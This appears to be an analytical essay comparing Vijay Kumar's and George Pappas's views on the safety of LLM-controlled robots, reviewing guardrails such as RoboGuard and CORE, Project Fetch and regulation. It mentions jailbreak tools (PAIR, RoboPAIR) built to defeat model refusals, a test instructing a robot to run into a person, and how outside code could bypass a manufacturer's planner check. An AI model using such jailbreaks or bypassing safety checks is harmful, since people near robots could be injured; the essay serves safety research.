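| Source of the safety rules | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| CORE, from camera images | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
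| Rules an LLM wrote before deployment | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

The score of zero for obstacle avoidance means little, because the researchers deliberately chose hazards that it cannot handle. The comparison with rules written in advance is more informative, because that version enforced its rules in the same way and differed only in that it had no information about the scene. This comparison supports the argument in *Beyond alignment* that a robot has to judge safety from context.

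In laboratory tests on a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 safe trials and 13 of 15 unsafe trials (86.6% each), which is too few trials for a precise estimate. Most of the failures came from missing a hazard or misjudging its location.

Delay is another weakness. The VLM took 4.1 seconds per answer, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second travels about 2 metres. In some simulated failures, the VLM identified the danger, but too late.

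Ravichandran and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee that at least 90% of the robot's journeys will stay within safe areas. It holds if the VLM detects hazards about as reliably as it did in their sample, the robot starts at least 4 metres from any unsafe area, and the robot detects an unsafe area before entering it. Even then, up to one journey in ten could enter an unsafe area, which falls well short of Kumar's 2024 aim of allowing only acceptable actions.

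CORE also controls only where the robot goes. It would not stop a robot from secretly filming someone from a permitted spot, but RoboGuard could forbid the filming under its privacy rule.

### Moving the safeguards on board

A guardrail that runs on GPT-4o needs the kind of radio link that Kumar wanted autonomous robots to do without. In the 2025 project outline *Grounded Generative Intelligence for Safe and Efficient Physical AI*, Pappas, Hassani and Kumar propose running both planning and safety checks on the robot itself, for use in places with poor connections, such as farms, forests and disaster areas. They plan to train small language models to imitate large planners, and to build a module that turns written safety rules into constraints for the scene and keeps checking actions against new sensor data.

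The planning half already works fairly well. *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues, 2025, with Kumar as last author) presents a method called PRISM. GPT-4o generates environments and tasks, and an existing planner solves them with part of each environment hidden, so it has to explore. The resulting plans are used to train Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a robot's computer. In SPINE, the small model succeeded in 13.5% of tasks before this training and 92% after it, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. It also answered more than a second faster than GPT-4o did over a simulated satellite-type connection.

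The small model's safety does not improve along with its performance. According to the PRISM paper, the small model is likely to inherit the large one's vulnerabilities, so the paper recommends pairing it with a safeguard such as RoboGuard. But the published tests of RoboGuard used GPT-4o, which needs a network connection. If a robot with that combination lost its connection, it could still plan but would have no guardrail. CORE is closer to being able to run on the robot itself because it uses Gemma 3 27B, an open model that CORE's designers consider near the limit of what many robots' computers can run. The PRISM paper also suggests training the small model to be safe, which would add the third line of defence from *Beyond alignment*.

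### What these systems cannot guarantee

Researchers outside the group have also argued for several layers of protection. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a "decision gate" that screens plans and an "action gate" that adjusts movements just before the motors carry them out. RoboGuard is a decision gate in this sense, and CORE's barrier function works as an action gate. The paper reports no tests of the full design.

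Its main example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects near children might stop the robot, leaving it holding the pan beside the child. The proposed design instead enlarges the keep-out zone around the child, perhaps from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and the robot slows down, goes around and puts the pan somewhere else. RoboGuard's all-or-nothing check cannot do this. CORE could widen the margin, but it only adjusts movements, so it does not choose a new place for the pan.

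Kim and colleagues also want a guardrail to be independent of the model it supervises, with separate training objectives and as little shared training data as possible. RoboGuard's tests did not meet that standard, because GPT-4o both wrote the plans and interpreted the safety rules. Keeping the user's words from the copy that interprets the rules blocks a malicious instruction, but it doesn't help when both copies miss the same hazard. If GPT-4o fails to recognise a container as hazardous, the planner may send the robot to it and the guard may write no constraint to prevent that. Kim and colleagues concede that switching to another company's model would help less than it seems to, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data.

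Neither system meets Barez's demand for protections that work even when the AI is wrong. RoboGuard's plan checker and CORE's barrier function are conventional software, but an AI model decides what they enforce.

Both systems also depend on perception. In one of RoboGuard's demonstrations, the researchers told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore, then added a constraint once a person appeared on the map. If the detector had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no constraint to enforce. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly corrupted one would lead to unsafe behaviour. More sensor data does not always help. Two of the other guardrails in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues became worse at stopping harm when they received camera images as well as text,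 possibly because ordinary household scenes made dangerous requests look harmless.

The physical hazards that Kumar emphasised have received the least attention. RoboGuard's temporal logic deals with which actions a robot takes and in what order, and its designers say it may not suit cases where safety depends on the robot's dynamics. CORE does control speed, but the motion model in its tests leaves out inertia and momentum by assuming that the robot reaches any commanded velocity immediately. The error may be small for a robot walking slowly through a laboratory, but the CORE paper says high-speed driving would require a more accurate model and more complex controls.

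## How do Kumar's views compare with those of George Pappas?

Kumar and Pappas, who have done much of this research together, mostly agree. Both think robots run by LLMs are too easy to misuse, but both want to keep building them. Pappas talks more about whether a robot understands its situation, while Kumar's latest remarks are about physics. Pappas has also been blunter about possible deaths and has called for more regulation.

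Pappas is a professor of electrical and systems engineering at Penn. His fields include control theory, robotics and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification), according to Aristotle University of Thessaloniki's *Pappas George*, an entry in a directory of Greek academics. He was the engineering school's associate dean for research when the RoboPAIR study came out, as Wojcik notes, so he worked in Kumar's administration as well as writing papers with him. Robey and colleagues' *Beyond alignment* is better evidence of Pappas's views than of Kumar's, because Pappas is its senior author, listed last of nine, and Kumar is listed sixth.

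Kumar came to the subject after decades of building robots, while Pappas's team had been attacking chatbots. In 2023 the team created PAIR, an algorithm that finds prompts to jailbreak LLMs, which led to RoboPAIR. This history appears in Fast Forward's *Researchers Study the Safety of AI-Powered Robots*, an English account of an interview that Pappas gave to the Greek news agency APE-MPE, days after *Beyond alignment* came out in April 2026.

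### What each said in October 2024

In the RoboPAIR news release, Pappas said that "at this moment, large language models are just not safe enough" when people connect them to the physical world. Kumar's view that engineers should fix the technology before anyone relies on it follows from that assessment.

Pappas's phrase "at this moment", though, leaves open the possibility that a better model will solve the problem, whereas Kumar's word "intrinsic" suggests a weakness that a better model might still have. Pappas's claim is easier to test, because researchers can repeat the attacks on each new model. But "safe enough" needs a threshold, as Kumar's condition does, and neither of them gave one. Pappas's evidence came from deliberate attacks, so it could not show how often a robot would injure someone when its user meant no harm.

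By 2026 Pappas had moved closer to Kumar's concern with deployment. He asked in the interview how safe it was to put language models into robots so quickly and sell the robots as products, and said there were already "thousands of such robots out there". That number is plausible, although language models don't control all humanoid robots. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. If Pappas is right, companies had not waited for the repairs that Kumar wanted first.

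### Hot water

Kumar's and Pappas's remarks in an April 2026 announcement from GRASP Lab seem to differ more. Kumar spoke of inertia, momentum and irreversible effects. Pappas said a robot needs the judgment to see when a reasonable request becomes dangerous "because of what's in the room". He said it is fine to pour hot water into a mug, but not onto someone's hand.

Suppose a robot is about to pour hot water from a kettle 20 centimetres above a mug, and someone's hand is in the way. Barez, who uses almost the same example, points out that the tilt, flow rate and trajectory are the same whether the water lands in the mug or on a hand. A preset limit on speed or force would therefore allow the robot to scald the person. Preventing this requires a system that detects the hand and can infer that hot water would burn it.

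Kumar's point applies to the same accident. Water takes about 0.2 seconds to fall 20 centimetres, and the robot cannot take back what it has poured. If the hand appears during the pour, even a perfect judgment may come too late. The two explanations are compatible, because context determines whether the action is harmful, while physics determines how much time there is to prevent the harm and whether anyone can undo it.

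A company with a limited budget would still spend it differently depending on whose reason it followed. Pappas's reason favours better perception, more safety examples in the training data, and models that can interpret a scene. Kumar's favours brakes, force sensors and speed limits that work even when the AI is wrong. Kim and colleagues call Pappas's concern "decision safety" and Kumar's "action safety". An online essay, *Open questions in physical AI safety*, argues that existing methods already handle action safety well and that decision safety is the new problem that came with foundation models. On that view, most of the research money should go to Pappas's concern.

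That doesn't mean a company should rely on the model's judgment. Kim and colleagues argue that safety training does not place a barrier that the model can't bypass between its decisions and the robot's movements. Even a well-aligned model may misjudge a hazard unlike anything in its training, and then nothing outside the model will stop the robot. A limit on gripping force would still work in that case. It is probably sensible to install the hard limits first, because engineers know how to build them, and to do the research on judgment meanwhile.

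Safeguards can also interfere with useful work. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) presents two case studies of vision-language models that generate forceful robot movements. The safeguards reduced both harmful and helpful contact with people's bodies. This supports Pappas's call for something subtler than the refusals chatbots learned through alignment, since a robot that refuses to press on anyone's arm can't help with a bandage.

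Pappas doesn't want to rely on judgment alone either. He told the news agency that robots will need many layers of safety, as aircraft do, and *Fast Forward* describes filters on both language and the execution of commands. One layer is not enough. Rachman and colleagues note that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. A second layer that caught 99% of those would leave one, provided it did not tend to miss the same hazards as the first.

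### Project Fetch

Pappas limited his 2024 judgment to "this moment", and LLMs have since become much better at operating robots. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment from August of that year. The company randomly divided researchers from its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and gave each team a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own control programs, and finally tried to make the robot find and retrieve the ball by itself.

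The team that could use Anthropic's model Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. A single contest between two teams is weak evidence of how much Claude helped.

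The event most relevant to Kumar's and Pappas's views was an accident in which the team using Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away, and the organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. Nobody had jailbroken the robot, and the command would have been harmless in an empty warehouse, so the danger came from what was in the room, as Pappas would say. But software that stopped the robot in front of any obstacle would have prevented the accident without any subtle judgment. Here Kumar's emphasis on physics leads to the simpler solution.

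A second *Project Fetch* report (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a test in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, tried the programming tasks alone. A researcher connected a laptop to the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and the move to each new task. Anthropic had found in 2025 that an earlier model, Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks without human help.

| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that both human teams completed |
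|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it controlled the pushes poorly. Ilie and colleagues contrast this with people using a handheld controller, who could see the ball going off course and adjust. The model was quick at taking control of an unfamiliar robot but bad at delicate contact. That combination is awkward for safety because driving a robot into somebody takes much less skill than pouring water safely beside a hand.

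The experiment also raises a problem for addressing vulnerabilities before deployment. Pappas worried about companies that put language models into the robots they sell. In the second phase of Project Fetch, Claude instead operated an off-the-shelf robot through a connected laptop, using code it had written. If a manufacturer had put a check like RoboGuard only in its own planning software, an outside program could bypass it. A speed limit in the robot's motor controller would still apply, whichever model gave the commands. The outside model might refuse a harmful request, but PAIR and RoboPAIR were designed to defeat such refusals.

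### Optimism, weapons and law

Eight months before the RoboPAIR announcement, Kumar and Pappas were both promoting Penn's new undergraduate degree in AI, which Pappas was to lead. In *Penn Engineering Launches First Ivy League Undergraduate Degree in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Kumar called AI "one of the most promising yet challenging opportunities" the world faces and hoped that graduates would make it a force for good. Pappas said that realising AI's potential for positive social impact was one of engineering's most important challenges. Their remarks were nearly the same, and neither man mentioned physical danger. The occasion was partly a thank-you to the donors, so the remarks are weak evidence of how worried either man was.

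Their tones differ more in 2026. In *A Statement from the Dean*, written some time after that year's May graduation, Kumar calls himself "a dedicated optimist" about engineers' ability to meet great challenges, including the responsible use of AI. He lists among the school's work new engineering frameworks that researchers "are collaborating to establish" to ensure that AI-powered robots can operate safely alongside people. This wording suggests that the work he announced in October 2024 is still going on, and his optimism about engineers doesn't imply that the robots are safe now.

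Kumar has sometimes been more cautious about robotics. In Robohub's podcast *Smart Swarms with Vijay Kumar* (2017), he talked about setting realistic expectations for the technology, and in 2019 he similarly expressed doubts about robots that learn how to act. Expectations have since risen quickly. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who now expects robots to be part of daily life in five to ten years. Three years ago, he would have said that this would probably not happen in his lifetime.

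Pappas was more direct than Kumar about what could go wrong. He told the news agency that language models interacting with the physical world could lead to loss of life or environmental disasters. Kumar's phrase "irreversible effects" includes deaths only implicitly. Pappas can also be optimistic, especially about his own group's work. Fast Forward reports that RoboGuard reduces problems from jailbreaking by 95%, a much larger reduction than Wang and colleagues measured in their independent test.

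Pappas also said that AI-powered robots are already in use in armed conflicts, though the article doesn't specify the conflicts or the machines. Kumar's closest remark is his 2019 comment on how easy robots are to weaponise. Neither man proposes a ban on autonomous weapons or mentions human extinction in these statements.

Kumar and Pappas differ most clearly on law. Pappas praised the European Union's AI Act as pioneering but said that robots will need more developed regulatory proposals. He did not say what the new rules should require. Kumar asks nothing of regulators in the two news releases or his dean's statement. His job may partly explain this, since a dean writing to alumni and supporters has less reason to discuss legislation than a professor answering a journalist's questions about danger.

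### How independent are the two views?

Kumar's agreement with Pappas adds little to the evidence for either man's view. They co-wrote the papers on SPINE, RoboPAIR, RoboGuard and CORE, as well as *Beyond alignment*, so they mostly draw on the same experiments. They also share funders. The US National Science Foundation and the Army Research Laboratory funded the RoboPAIR study, and the funders of *Beyond alignment* included DARPA and the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. In their October 2025 project outline, Pappas and colleagues, including Kumar, say their joint work would position Penn to lead in the field. Kim and colleagues' argument for several layers of protection is more useful as a second opinion because it comes from outside the group.

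The differences in the news releases are also weak evidence that the two men disagree. The April 2026 announcement quotes five of the paper's authors, each on a different point, and a writer quoting that many people has good reason to avoid repetition. Pappas may also have talked about momentum, and Kumar about context, in remarks that Penn didn't use.

By then, Kumar had endorsed the argument about context as a co-author of the February 2026 CORE paper by Ravichandran and colleagues. His October 2024 reference to social norms is closer to Pappas's hot water example than to his own later remark about inertia. The example may not have been Pappas's alone either, since Barez, another co-author, also uses it.

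Pappas called for further regulation in a separate interview, so the way Penn assigned quotations cannot explain that call. Kumar may well agree with it, but the view cannot be attributed to him unless he says so.
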